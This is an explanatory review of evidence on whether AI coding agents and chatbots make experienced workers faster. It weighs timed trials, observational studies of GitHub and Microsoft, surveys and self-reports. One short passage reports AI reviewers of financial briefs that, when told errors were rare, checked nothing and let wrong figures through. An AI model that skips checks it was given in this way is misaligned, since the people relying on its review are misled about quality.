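Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither result shows on its own that AI made developers faster. The change since the first trial is somewhat better evidence. If the two groups were independent samples and the true effect had stayed the same, a change from +19% to −18% would occur by chance about 1 time in 40. But the groups overlap, and six of the original 16 developers did not return, so this estimate is rough.

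The estimated improvement also depends on how it is calculated. Using total hours instead of the typical task, Lijo finds that the returning developers' time fell by 25%, but draws no conclusion from so few people. The new developers gained less, although gains should be larger on smaller and newer projects if the delegation view is right. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

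### Who and what the trial missed

Selection effects are a bigger problem than the small sample. More developers than before said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even for pay and on tasks they chose themselves. One compared it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. If those who refuse are the ones who gain most from AI, the trial underestimates the average gain. This is plausible but not certain, because developers in the first trial also expected AI to help them, and it slowed them down.

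Developers who did take part held some tasks back, which lowers the measured time saving. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Others submitted tasks but were less likely to finish them when METR didn't allow AI, and one finished none of those. If they abandoned the most tedious ones, the tasks they finished without AI would be unusually quick, and AI would look less useful than it was.

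METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour. This gave them less reason to put up with working without AI, which probably made both refusals and missing tasks more common. METR thinks rising expectations of AI mattered more than pay, but some refusals may still reflect the lower pay rather than better tools.

Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble recording their time. Suppose an agent works on a task for 40 minutes, and the developer spends 10 minutes on it and 30 on something else. Recording 40 minutes makes AI look slower than it was, but recording 10 leaves out any time lost to switching between tasks. This could bias the result in either direction. So could differences in quality, because some developers wrote different amounts of documentation and tests when they had AI.

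METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true gain, and that the data are "only very weak evidence" for how much the gain has grown. These conclusions are compatible because the most serious selection effects probably push the estimates down, but by an unknown amount.

An independent reanalysis of METR's public data roughly estimates that AI saved developers 6% of their time on average, and about 25% for the developer who gained most. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, compared with 5% on the rest. This supports the assumption that AI helps more on the missing tasks, although the analyst chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a larger difference.

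According to the reanalysis, the average saving would be about 20% if half the tasks and half the developers were missing from the data and resembled the most favourable cases in it. But the missing cases may be unlike any in the data, as a task that falls from 20 hours to 2 would be.

### Early gains that fade

Trials that last a few months can also miss what happens to a project later. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) tracked 807 open-source projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. It dated each adoption from a settings file that developers can save with their code, and compared the projects with 1,380 similar ones that had no such file.

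In the first month, adopters added 281% more lines of code than expected and made 55% more commits. In the second month the increases were 48% and 14.5%. After that the researchers found no significant gain. Warnings from a program that checks code for likely faults rose by 30% and stayed high. Code complexity, a measure of how hard the code is to understand, rose by 41% and also stayed high.

The researchers also found that projects added less code after they became more complex or produced more warnings. If AI caused the extra complexity, developers may have later lost some of the time they first saved. But much of the increase in complexity came from the projects getting bigger. After allowing for size and other changes, Cursor was associated with about 9% more complexity.

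As in other matched studies, the early burst may partly reflect busy periods that developers had already planned. The median project had three contributors and 203 commits, so these results are also weak evidence about experienced developers on large, old projects.

### Agents in projects that already used AI

Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), three members of the same research group, then asked in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* whether agents help a project that already uses AI. They dated each project's adoption of agents by its first agent-written pull request, which for most projects came in the spring or summer of 2025. They found no sign of earlier AI tools in 401 projects, while 117 others already had settings files for AI editors.

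| | No earlier AI editor | Earlier AI editor |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% |
| Lines of code added | +77% | −6% |
| Code complexity | +35% | +43% |

In the second group, commits rose for about three months and then fell. Six months after adoption, they were around 35% below the expected level. Agarwal and colleagues see this as a sign of diminishing returns to AI assistance. On that reading, the first AI tool provides most of the gain in speed, and later ones mainly add complexity.

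There are reasons to doubt this. The projects with earlier AI editors were more popular and received more pull requests, so their maintainers may have been unable to review changes any faster. The estimate for their commits is also imprecise, compatible with anything from a 14% fall to a 23% rise. The editors that the researchers looked for included Cursor and Windsurf, which had their own agents, so some of these projects may have been adding a second agent rather than their first.

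A larger study at Microsoft suggests the opposite. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) examined the company's use of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI from January to April 2026. Engineers already had Copilot's autocomplete, chat and agent mode in their editors, so any gain was beyond what those older tools provided.

The researchers compared engineers who started using either new agent in the first full week of January with engineers who never used one. Those who started merged an estimated 24% more pull requests than they would have without the agents. The increase was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a decline small enough to be due to chance. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened three months earlier and found no effect, as they should have.

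Engineers with 5 to 15 years at Microsoft merged 21.5% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they did not use one. The increase was larger both for engineers with more than 15 years at the company and for newer staff. If agents caused these increases, long-serving engineers now gain a good deal from them.

However, an engineer may spend one week in planning meetings and the next writing code. The second week would have more agent use and more pull requests even if the agents did not raise output. Murphy-Hill and colleagues therefore treat the weekly comparison as an association. Their employer sells one of the two tools. Their measure of output also leaves out quality, which matters because complexity rose in the open-source projects.

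### Trying the AI first

Most of the evidence on newer tools comes from programming. For other professions, the estimates in *GDPval* are a useful guide to what better models could do.

Nobody timed experts as they reviewed drafts and redid the failures. The estimates combine separate measurements, which Lijo sets out. The expert needs 404 minutes to do an average task by hand and 109 to review a draft, and GPT-5 needs about 4.5 minutes to write one. Graders preferred its draft to the expert's own work 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the other 61%, the average time is:

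4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

That is 1.12 times as fast as working by hand. An expert who keeps asking for new drafts until one passes would need about 2.6 drafts and 291 minutes on average. This gives the higher estimate, 1.39 times as fast. It assumes that each new draft is as likely to pass as the first, but a model that gets a task wrong once may well get it wrong again.

Experts can often repair a bad draft instead of starting again. If a repair took a quarter as long as doing the whole task, the expert would be 2.3 times as fast with a single draft from GPT-5. A better model would also help. The table keeps the other times the same and assumes that the expert tries the model once and redoes every task it fails. Only the first row uses a measured success rate.

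| Share of drafts that pass | Average time | Times as fast as by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 39% | 360 minutes | 1.1 |
| 70% | 235 minutes | 1.7 |
| 90% | 154 minutes | 2.6 |
| 100% | 114 minutes | 3.6 |

Better models could therefore triple an expert's speed on these long tasks even if reviewing the work got no faster. After that, further gains would have to come almost entirely from faster reviewing.

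### Evidence on the agents of late 2026

Current agents are much more capable than those in METR's trials. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities models need for AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its November release and judged it a substantial step above an earlier model, Fable 5.1, on tasks whose results are easy to verify.

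Ordinary office work is harder to verify. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A model below that standard can still save an employee time, but the employee has to check and finish its work.

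No published trial appears to have timed experienced people on their own routine work with and without these agents. Researchers would have to persuade people to give up AI for half their tasks, and the trial would have to be large. Lijo calculates that METR's first trial could reliably detect only effects of about 25% or more, and that detecting a 10% effect would take about 1,350 tasks.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the first difficulty by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model, and METR randomly assigned them to use Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast. This is good evidence that better models can still help people who already use AI. It does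 not show how either group would have done without AI, and participants worked on a task METR had set rather than one they did every week.

A second trial did include a group without free access to an agent. In Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), 400 social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents received Claude Code for two months, starting in March 2026. Six months later they had started 14% more research projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers.

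AI use differed only modestly between the two groups. For data analysis, 42% of those with free access used AI, compared with 35% of the control group, so the trial may understate an agent's effect on a researcher who uses it heavily. People who had not adopted agents by 2026 may also have had less use for them. Starting a project is not a routine task, so the result is weak evidence about how long a researcher needs to clean a familiar dataset.

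Experts at AI companies have had longer to adapt to AI tools. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up research there. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A company can also speed up because its staff delegate work they would never have done by hand, so the estimate doesn't measure how much time experts save on familiar tasks.

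### What better agents change in the break-even condition

By the break-even condition, experienced workers should gain from agents that fail less often, because less time goes to repairs. They should also gain from agents that can search a project's files, because these need less description of the task, although the worker still has to supply whatever nobody has written down.

Newer tools can also make workers wait longer. One senior engineer in the Microsoft study said that a coding assignment often took 5 to 10 clarifying prompts, and that each round took 10 to 15 minutes. That adds up to between 50 minutes and two and a half hours, compared with two minutes in the invented example. But the engineer could review designs or attend meetings in the meantime. A long wait may therefore take up less of the worker's time than one too short to use for other work, as long as switching between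 tasks is not disruptive. It may have been for the top agents at Alibaba.

Checking time is harder to reduce. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied software teams at 718 firms and found that review times rose after firms adopted agents. Reviewers also wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of changes. More accurate AI tools should eventually help, but Lijo's model of checking implies that progress will be slow. With the figures from the earlier example, cutting the error rate to a tenth saves about 12 minutes of checking per draft, as long as errors remain common enough to be worth looking for.

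A worker who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are can save the same 12 minutes by checking less. But the mistakes that get through then waste more time than the checking would have taken, for a net loss of about 33 minutes per draft.

Reusing one description for ten similar tasks, as in the earlier example, saves more time if the expert also does other work while the agent runs. With an agent that fails 5% of the time, tasks that take 200 minutes by hand would then take 99.5 minutes of the expert's time, with 12 spent on describing the tasks, 80 on checking the results and 7.5 on repairs. A more reliable agent could save at most 7.5 minutes more unless it also made the results quicker to check.

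The expert could ask a second AI to do the checking. Lijo tested this with AI reviewers of short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. Reviewers given the true error rate caught every mistake. When Lijo told them the rate was 3%, most checked nothing, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. Someone still has to find out how often the first AI is wrong, and for a new kind of task that means checking its work by hand.

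## What experienced workers report, and how far to trust it

There are few timed trials of current AI agents, so much of the recent evidence about experienced workers comes from their own reports. These reports can explain things that timing data doesn't show, such as why a programmer might enjoy a tool that slows them down. They are much less reliable on how much time a tool saves.

### Less effort, but not less time

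Since 2012, Domenic Denicola has maintained jsdom, a program of more than a million lines of code that imitates most of a web browser. In METR's early-2025 trial, he did 19 tasks on jsdom over about a month of weekends. He was allowed to use AI on nine of the tasks.

Denicola was surprised by how badly Cursor's agent fit in with the existing code. When he asked for new tests, it ignored the conventions in the many examples in neighbouring folders. He refined his instructions until it wrote three or four tests in a row that needed no changes, but then it would go wrong in some bizarre way and he would have to restart it. He sometimes found the work more engaging, because getting the agent to do everything became a game that was more fun than typing out a lot of similar tests, but he doesn't think it was faster.

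One person discussing the trial online had heard others say that AI saved them no time but left them less tired, and wondered whether people judge their productivity by how good they feel at the end of the day. If so, some reported speed gains are really reductions in effort. These are worth having, but they don't give employers the extra hours they may have planned for.

Other accounts describe losing a settled routine. Without AI, Denicola sat down and wrote code he knew well, with no distractions. A second participant, who works on the software behind the discussion site LessWrong, wrote about opening Facebook or X while an agent ran and staying there much longer than the agent needed. This developer was more conscientious during the trial, and Denicola says METR's screen recording kept him focused too. Waiting may therefore waste more time in ordinary work than it did in the trial. Some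 programmers also miss writing code themselves. One said they would probably change careers if the job became mostly reviewing an agent's code.

Denicola expected one of his AI tasks to take 30 minutes, but it took more than four hours. He points out that it might have taken even longer by hand. METR's estimate for the LessWrong developer alone was also very uncertain, ranging from a 200% slowdown to a 40% speedup.

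### The limit set by review

Rachel Andrew, who has worked on the web since 1996, gives a more favourable account from technical writing in *Where's the holistic AI productivity data?* (2026). She has used agents to improve whole sets of documentation, which would have been hard to justify doing by hand. But she reviews an agent's work as she would a very junior writer's, and thinks the need for review limits how much anyone can gain. She also doubts that a less knowledgeable person could get the same quality from the same tools, which fits the judgement view.

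Andrew compares the benefit to finally learning to use a spreadsheet properly. She has moved more of her repetitive work into ordinary Python scripts. Someone who never learned to write scripts may credit AI with savings that a script could have provided years ago.

Individual reports can also leave out other people's time. Suppose a writer saves an hour by handing in an AI draft, and an editor spends an extra 50 minutes fixing it. The writer can truthfully report saving an hour, but the company has saved ten minutes.

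Few workers check their impressions of AI tools as carefully as the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto did. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, describes how Hashimoto did jobs by hand and then made an agent reproduce the results without seeing his solutions. At first, using the agent took him longer than doing the work by hand. The comparison probably favors the agent, because someone who has just solved a problem knows exactly what to ask for. Hashimoto later set aside time to start agents at the end of the day, when he had little energy left for other work.

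### Mathematics and work that people used to skip

The most enthusiastic account from outside software is Amazon Science's *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research*. Its authors, who study the theory of machine learning, used agents to write in three weeks a mathematical paper that would normally have taken months. They already knew the outline of the proofs, so the agents filled in the details and wrote them out formally, and the authors corrected the draft. This is close to the best case for delegation, because the experts could describe the work briefly, would have needed a long time to do it by hand, and could recognise mistakes.

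Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, said in March 2026 that he still did the core of his work with pen and paper, according to The Decoder. He said that if he left out the extra elements that AI makes possible, he would not finish a paper much faster than before. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him for a podcast, summed this up as papers becoming "richer and broader, but not deeper". Tao's assessment may already be out of date, because models have improved considerably since March.

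Tao does delegate some familiar work. At an event hosted by OpenAI, he said he hands over lemmas (small intermediate results) when he thinks he knows the proof but can't be bothered to do the calculations. He has also used AI for work he would otherwise have skipped. The Decoder describes a case in which AI wrote the code for a numerical search that would have taken him hours. Without AI, he would probably have tried a more theoretical approach.

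Programmers report similar changes. Willison always hated writing tests before the code because it was tedious and slowed him down. He now has agents do it and considers tests "effectively free". He used to avoid this task, so the agents aren't speeding up work he already did.

### Why speed gains exceed value gains

New tasks like these make it hard to say how much someone has gained. Suppose a researcher who works 40 hours a week would need ten hours to build an interactive dashboard for their data by hand. The dashboard would be worth only two hours of their ordinary work, so they never build it. Then an agent cuts the time to one hour. The researcher builds the dashboard and spends the other 39 hours as before, without AI.

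| Question | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster can the researcher do the old work? | 40 ÷ 40 | 0% |
| How much more was the week's work worth? | (39 + 2) ÷ 40 | 2.5% |
| How much longer would this week's work have taken without AI? | (39 + 10) ÷ 40 | 22.5% |

The researcher could truthfully say that AI made the dashboard ten times as fast to build and that the week's work would have taken 49 hours without it, even though AI added only as much value that week as one extra hour of work.

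METR (2026) shows that if people know how much AI speeds up each task and choose their tasks well, the value gain generally falls between the gain on old tasks and the gain on new tasks. It is at least as large as the gain on old tasks, because a worker could always keep the old mix. It is no larger than the gain on new tasks, because a researcher who uses AI to build a dashboard, for example, would have built it by hand if it had been worth ten hours of work. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) gives the mathematics and discusses "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has reduced the time they take.

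The gap between the measures grows as tools improve. In METR's example, an engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between documents and pull requests. The value of the day is √(documents × pull requests), so the engineer needs some of each. If AI doubles the speed of pull requests, the gain is 33% on the old mix of tasks, 41% in value and 50% on the new mix. If AI makes pull requests five times as fast, the gains are 67%, 124% and 200%. A worker's claim to be "three times as fast" therefore leaves much doubt about what the extra work is worth.

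### METR's survey

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers. They reported a median speed gain of 3x. Their median answers to three questions about value ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

A small amount of new work that takes little time with AI could explain much of this difference. METR imagines an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, that week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so the academic could report working 3.9 times as fast even if AI had not helped with anything else. METR was surprised that the gap between speed and value was not larger.

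Even the value figures may be too high, both because the response rate was 2% and because the questions were hard to answer. One asked how many months respondents would have needed to produce equally valuable work without AI, and another asked what fraction of the value they would have produced without it. The two answers should roughly agree, but they differed noticeably.

METR's own staff reported lower value gains than any other group. They knew that programmers in the early-2025 trial had misjudged AI's effect. METR leans weakly towards thinking that this knowledge made its staff's estimates more accurate, but they may have overcorrected, or their work may suit AI less well.

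METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It inspected public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It doubted the claims of another two and had too little information to judge two more. The seventh seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR suspected that the gain was more in quantity than in value.

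The survey's estimate for the past is another reason for caution. Respondents thought AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, which is about the gain that programmers in METR's trial mistakenly believed they were getting at the time. The survey covered different people, many of whom may really have gained, but the similarity suggests that both figures reflect the same kind of impression.

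Respondents seem to sincerely value the tools. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep using AI for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because a language model estimated the salaries and some respondents offered more than their entire wage.

### Estimating time from transcripts

A METR researcher tried another method, using 5,305 transcripts of work that seven technical staff did with Claude Code in January 2026. A language model read a shortened version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful parts by hand. The researcher divided this estimate by the time the staff member had spent with Claude Code, measured by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message.

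By this measure, the seven people were between 1.5 and 13 times as fast on the tasks they did with Claude Code. The METR analysis treats these figures as a "soft upper bound" on the true gain, partly because staff did work they would otherwise have skipped. For one person, such work made up 3.5 of the eight pull requests examined and about 47% of the estimated time by hand. The analysis also cites a survey in which Anthropic's employees said they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work Claude helped them with.

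The transcripts also leave out everything people did without Claude Code. Someone who codes four times as fast for four hours, but spends the other four hours in meetings, does 16 + 4 = 20 hours of work in an eight-hour day, which makes them 2.5 times as fast overall.

A third problem matters especially for experienced workers. The model estimated the time an experienced engineer would need, but the staff specialise in their tasks and do them faster. Suppose a job would take a typical experienced engineer 40 minutes, and a specialist 20 minutes alone or 16 with an agent. The method would give a speedup of 2.5 times, but the agent makes the specialist only 1.25 times as fast.

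The model's estimates were also longer than people's own in most of the 34 cases the researcher checked. Time spent with AI is hard to measure too. A single short message counts as ten minutes, but if a worker sends a message and then reads the agent's code for half an hour, most of the reading doesn't count. That omission could be serious on familiar tasks, where checking may take up most of the worker's time.

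The analysis also suggests how METR's trials could have missed real gains. The person with the highest figure kept more than two main agents running on average, while the others mostly used one at a time. Trials that time one task at a time give people little opportunity to benefit from running several agents at once. But the extra tasks done this way may be less valuable, and someone who already works like this may differ from colleagues in other ways.

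Kwa (2026), also at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher there produces. Others at METR disagree. That is a strong assumption, since agents may use more lines to do the same job, and code for a dashboard counts as much as code for an important experiment.

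### Evidence that people are attempting harder work

AI companies' records of what people ask their tools to do do not depend on anyone's memory. In the 500-company study of Cursor described earlier, Melas-Kyriazi reports that weekly messages per user rose 44% between July 2025 and March 2026. Messages with simple requests rose 22% and those with complex requests 68%. Developers first used better models to do more work of the same difficulty and moved to harder work after four to six weeks.

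This supports the idea that better tools lead people to attempt new things, but it does not show how much they finished. A developer may send more messages because the agent keeps getting something wrong. Cursor also has a commercial interest in the result. It repeats the 44% and 68% figures in material for finance chiefs, next to a finding that companies using the most AI had faster revenue growth. That link could exist because growing companies spend more on software.

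OpenAI's data on its own agent, Codex, show a larger change. According to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), the share of individual users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. But the number of active users more than quintupled over the same period, so some of the increase may come from new users who differ from earlier ones. OpenAI also counted requests whether or not Codex completed them well.

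The pattern extends beyond programming. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) studied users of Perplexity, which sells AI search and an agent called Computer. People asked the agent for kinds of work that rarely appeared in their searches and that more often crossed occupational boundaries. This comparison may overstate how much of the work was new, because someone who used to build a spreadsheet by hand would not have asked a search engine to build it.

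### Weighing reports against timed trials

*Vibe Coding* compares Anthropic's study of its own staff with METR's early-2025 trial, which used similar models, and attributes their different results solely to how they were measured. That goes too far, because the two groups also did different work. But METR's programmers misjudged how AI had affected their speed on tasks they had just finished, so mistaken reports explain at least some of the gap between reports and timings.

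Timed trials can err in the other direction and understate the value of AI. If researchers fix the tasks in advance, they cannot record the value of a dashboard that nobody would have listed. METR thinks its trials fall in between, because developers chose their tasks when AI was already available and had probably adjusted to it a little.

The two kinds of evidence give a lower and an upper limit only if people know how long AI takes. Suppose the dashboard takes four hours with the agent, but the researcher believes it takes one. The week's work is then worth 36 + 2 = 38 hours, a loss of 5%. It would still have taken 36 + 10 = 46 hours by hand, so the researcher could report a speed gain of 15%.

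Researchers could get better answers by asking for the most time a person would have been willing to spend on a new task without AI, which is two hours for the dashboard. Cunningham (2025) suggests tracking how the time people spend on a task changes as it gets quicker to do, which would show the task's value without asking them. METR recommends surveying managers, who see more of what the work is worth to the company. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* and concluded that labour productivity gains came mainly through innovation and demand. Executives may also overestimate the gains, particularly if they approved the purchase.

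A timed trial is a better guide than an experienced worker's own report to whether AI speeds up routine tasks, because the worker was already doing those tasks before AI. A payroll clerk who reports being three times as fast may be counting new charts and summaries that used to take too long to make. Timing the monthly payroll would show whether that job had become quicker, but the clerk's manager would still have to judge the value of the charts.

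## Whether faster tasks become more finished work

A speed gain on one task may add little to what a worker finishes in a week, because few jobs consist of one task. If a task takes up 30% of the time a job requires and AI halves it, the whole job takes 15% less time. Even if AI did the task instantly, the job would still take 70% as long as before.

This arithmetic is another reason experienced workers may gain little. Suppose a junior programmer writes code for 24 hours of a 40-hour week, while a senior colleague writes code for 8 and spends the rest on design, meetings and helping others with their problems. An agent that halves coding time saves the junior 12 hours and the senior 4, or 30% and 10% of their weeks. Researchers who measure weekly output could easily mistake this difference for evidence that the tool suits experts badly, even though it speeds up both programmers' coding equally.

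The saved hours also have to be put to good use. If a programmer finishes a change on Tuesday instead of Thursday, but a colleague can't look at it until Friday, the customer gains nothing from the earlier finish.

### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues measured how much of the gain from faster coding shows up in finished software. GitHub records each stage of the work: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests and finally releases, which are versions packaged for users.

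The researchers compared adopters of each tool with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The figures below cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial experimenting had passed.

| Weekly activity | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | All tools together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +180% |
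| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | +30% |

The last column includes autonomous agents except in the row for releases, because those agents cannot publish a release themselves. With autocomplete alone, commits rise by about 40%, and adding supervised agents brings the increase to about 140%. "Projects worked on" counts the different projects, finished or not, that a developer contributed to in a week.

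The last column adds separate estimates for different people. Some adopted autocomplete in 2022 and others adopted agents in 2025, so the researchers did not measure a 180% gain in any one group.

Several checks support the results for commits. Adopters and their matches followed similar trends before adoption. The researchers also applied the same method to GitHub Pro, a paid subscription without AI features, and found a short burst of activity but no lasting gain. The gain settled at 23% for Docker, a tool that packages software to run the same way on different computers. Docker may itself make developers more productive, so the researchers treat 23% as an upper limit on how much of the AI estimate could come from people adopting tools at busy times. The 109% gain for supervised agents is far above that limit.

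The estimate for releases is less certain. The researchers report much smaller effects for GitHub Pro and Docker at every stage, but the same amount of error would matter more for a gain of 20% than for one of 109%. The estimate also comes from the minority of developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, and it varies by product. Claude Code users published 29% more releases, while the estimates for GitHub's supervised agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero. Different kinds of developers may have chosen different products, so these figures are not a fair ranking of the tools.

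### Less active developers gained more

The researchers also divided developers into quarters by how many commits they made before adoption. With supervised agents, commits rose 217% in the least active quarter and 62% in the most active. With autocomplete the figures were 85% and 21%, and with autonomous agents 105% and 7%. They ranked each adopter by the average of the adopter's and the match's earlier activity, which should limit regression to the mean.

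The most active developers gained far more commits. They had been making about 21 a week, so a 62% increase is roughly 13 more, while the least active had been making 0.4 and gained less than one. The headline figures average each developer's percentage gain, so someone with one commit a month counts as much as someone with a hundred. When the four quarters of developers are weighted by their original output, supervised agents raise total commits by about 70% instead of 109%.

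Activity is also a poor measure of experience. The study covers only public projects, so an experienced developer who writes code all day for an employer and contributes to a public project once a month counts as inactive. The result resembles the smaller gains for strong workers in other studies, but a 62% increase among the busiest developers is still substantial.

### Why the gains shrink

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with someone's effort at the current stage. A pull request, for example, needs both code and a person to check and integrate it.

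How much extra code helps depends on the elasticity of substitution between code and checking, which measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, the two are useful only in a fixed ratio, like bicycle frames and wheels. Above 1, plenty of code could largely make up for a shortage of checking. The researchers estimate 0.25, which is close to the bicycle case.

If the previous stage delivers A times as much as before and human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage grows by this factor:

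[w × A⁻³ + (1 − w)]^(−1/3)

Here w is the weight on the input from the previous stage. The exponent is −3 because the elasticity is 0.25, and (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3.

A single stage with equal weights shows how strong the limit is. This illustration is not the paper's own. Setting w to 0.5 and raising the AI-assisted input 2.8 times, the same increase as for commits, gives:

[0.5 × 2.8⁻³ + 0.5]^(−1/3) ≈ 1.24

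When the AI-assisted input nearly triples, output rises by about 24%. Even if that input grew without limit, output would rise by only 26%, a ceiling the researchers also calculate.

The fitted model uses a weight of 0.75 and passes the gain through five successive stages. Starting from autocomplete's 228% increase in lines of code, it predicts about 9.1% more releases, close to the measured 10%. With the same numbers, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9.5%, so a better autocomplete tool would barely increase releases further unless something else changed.

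That conclusion depends heavily on the model. The researchers fitted two numbers to five results, assumed that every stage works alike, and describe the model as highly stylized. The model also keeps human effort at each stage fixed, so a developer who saves ten hours of coding never spends them on review. The share-of-time arithmetic assumes the opposite, that people can move saved hours freely to any work that needs doing. Most workplaces are probably somewhere in between. A programmer can use saved hours to review more code, but can't take over a colleague's decision.

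Releases may also be an incomplete measure of finished work. A team that publishes an update every month may keep that schedule but put twice as many improvements in each update. Some projects may need more than 30 weeks to turn extra code into a release, and the measured increase did build up gradually. Agents are known for writing long-winded code, which inflates line counts, but this does not explain why releases rose so much less than commits.

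### More apps, but not more use

The researchers also looked at app stores, because a developer can publish a release that nobody downloads. Between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps appeared each month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 appeared in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. The long decline in new Google Play apps stopped at about 42,000 a month and partly reversed. There was no acceleration on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

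Total use of new apps did not grow as more were released. The researchers added up the ratings (on the iPhone store) or downloads (on the other two stores) that each month's new apps received in their first three months, and the totals were flat or falling. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

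Many of the new apps may be poor, or good ones may go unnoticed among so many because people have limited time to look. The researchers can't distinguish between these explanations. Ratings and downloads also don't measure much of what experienced programmers produce, such as a fix to a bank's internal payment system or an improvement to an app that already has a million users.

### Time saved on email

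The same question arises in ordinary office work. Dillon and colleagues ran their field experiment between September 2023 and October 2024 with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's email, meeting and document software. The company's records showed how long people spent in each program, but not what they wrote.

Before the experiment, workers spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours. For workers who used it in at least half the weeks, the estimated reduction was 3.6 hours, or 31%. They answered about as many email conversations as before, did a little less email outside working hours, and had about four more hours a week in blocks of at least 30 minutes without email.

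Workers used Copilot most in meetings, but the time they spent in meetings did not change significantly. The number of documents they completed did not change significantly either, though that estimate is imprecise. Regular Word users had been completing about 0.76 documents a week, and the data are compatible with anything from a 4% fall to a 21% rise for frequent Copilot users.

The researchers attribute the difference to coordination. Anyone can change how they handle their own inbox, but shortening a weekly meeting requires everyone in it to agree. Only about 12% of the median participant's close colleagues also had access to Copilot. Participants with a higher share of Copilot users among their close colleagues did not change their habits much more than the others, but even for them the share averaged only 37%. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when a whole department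 has the tool and redesigns its work around it.

Time in each program is also a poor measure of finished work. An account manager who saves three hours on email may use them to visit a client, and Microsoft's records would not include the visit.

### Two years of chatbots in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers came from 11 occupations that AI was likely to affect early, including accountants, teachers, office clerks and software developers. The researchers linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024, so the results apply to chatbots of that period, not current agents.

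Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working hours on average. In a question that allowed more than one answer, 85% said they used the saved time for other tasks, about 30% said they spent more time on the same tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. In an interview quoted by Futurism, Humlum asked, "Is the marginal task I'm shifting my work toward a productive task?"

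Chatbot users earned 4–9% more than similar non-users, but they already earned more before ChatGPT existed. When the researchers compared changes in earnings and hours since then, they found no detectable effect of chatbot use and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. They also found no detectable effect among people who used chatbots daily or who reported saving more than an hour on the days they used them.

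This is strong evidence that chatbots had not yet changed pay, but weak evidence about output, which the researchers did not measure. If a clerk on a fixed salary processes 3% more files in the same hours, the records show no change. According to Fortune (2025), an earlier version of the study estimated that only 3–7% of productivity gains reached workers' pay. At that rate, a 3% gain would raise earnings by at most about 0.2%, which is far too small for the study to detect.

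Chatbot users were, however, more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation since late 2022, especially IT support. Chatbots may help people enter unfamiliar work, or people who have just changed jobs may find more use for chatbots. Either explanation would fit the finding that newcomers in customer support gained more from AI than experienced workers did.

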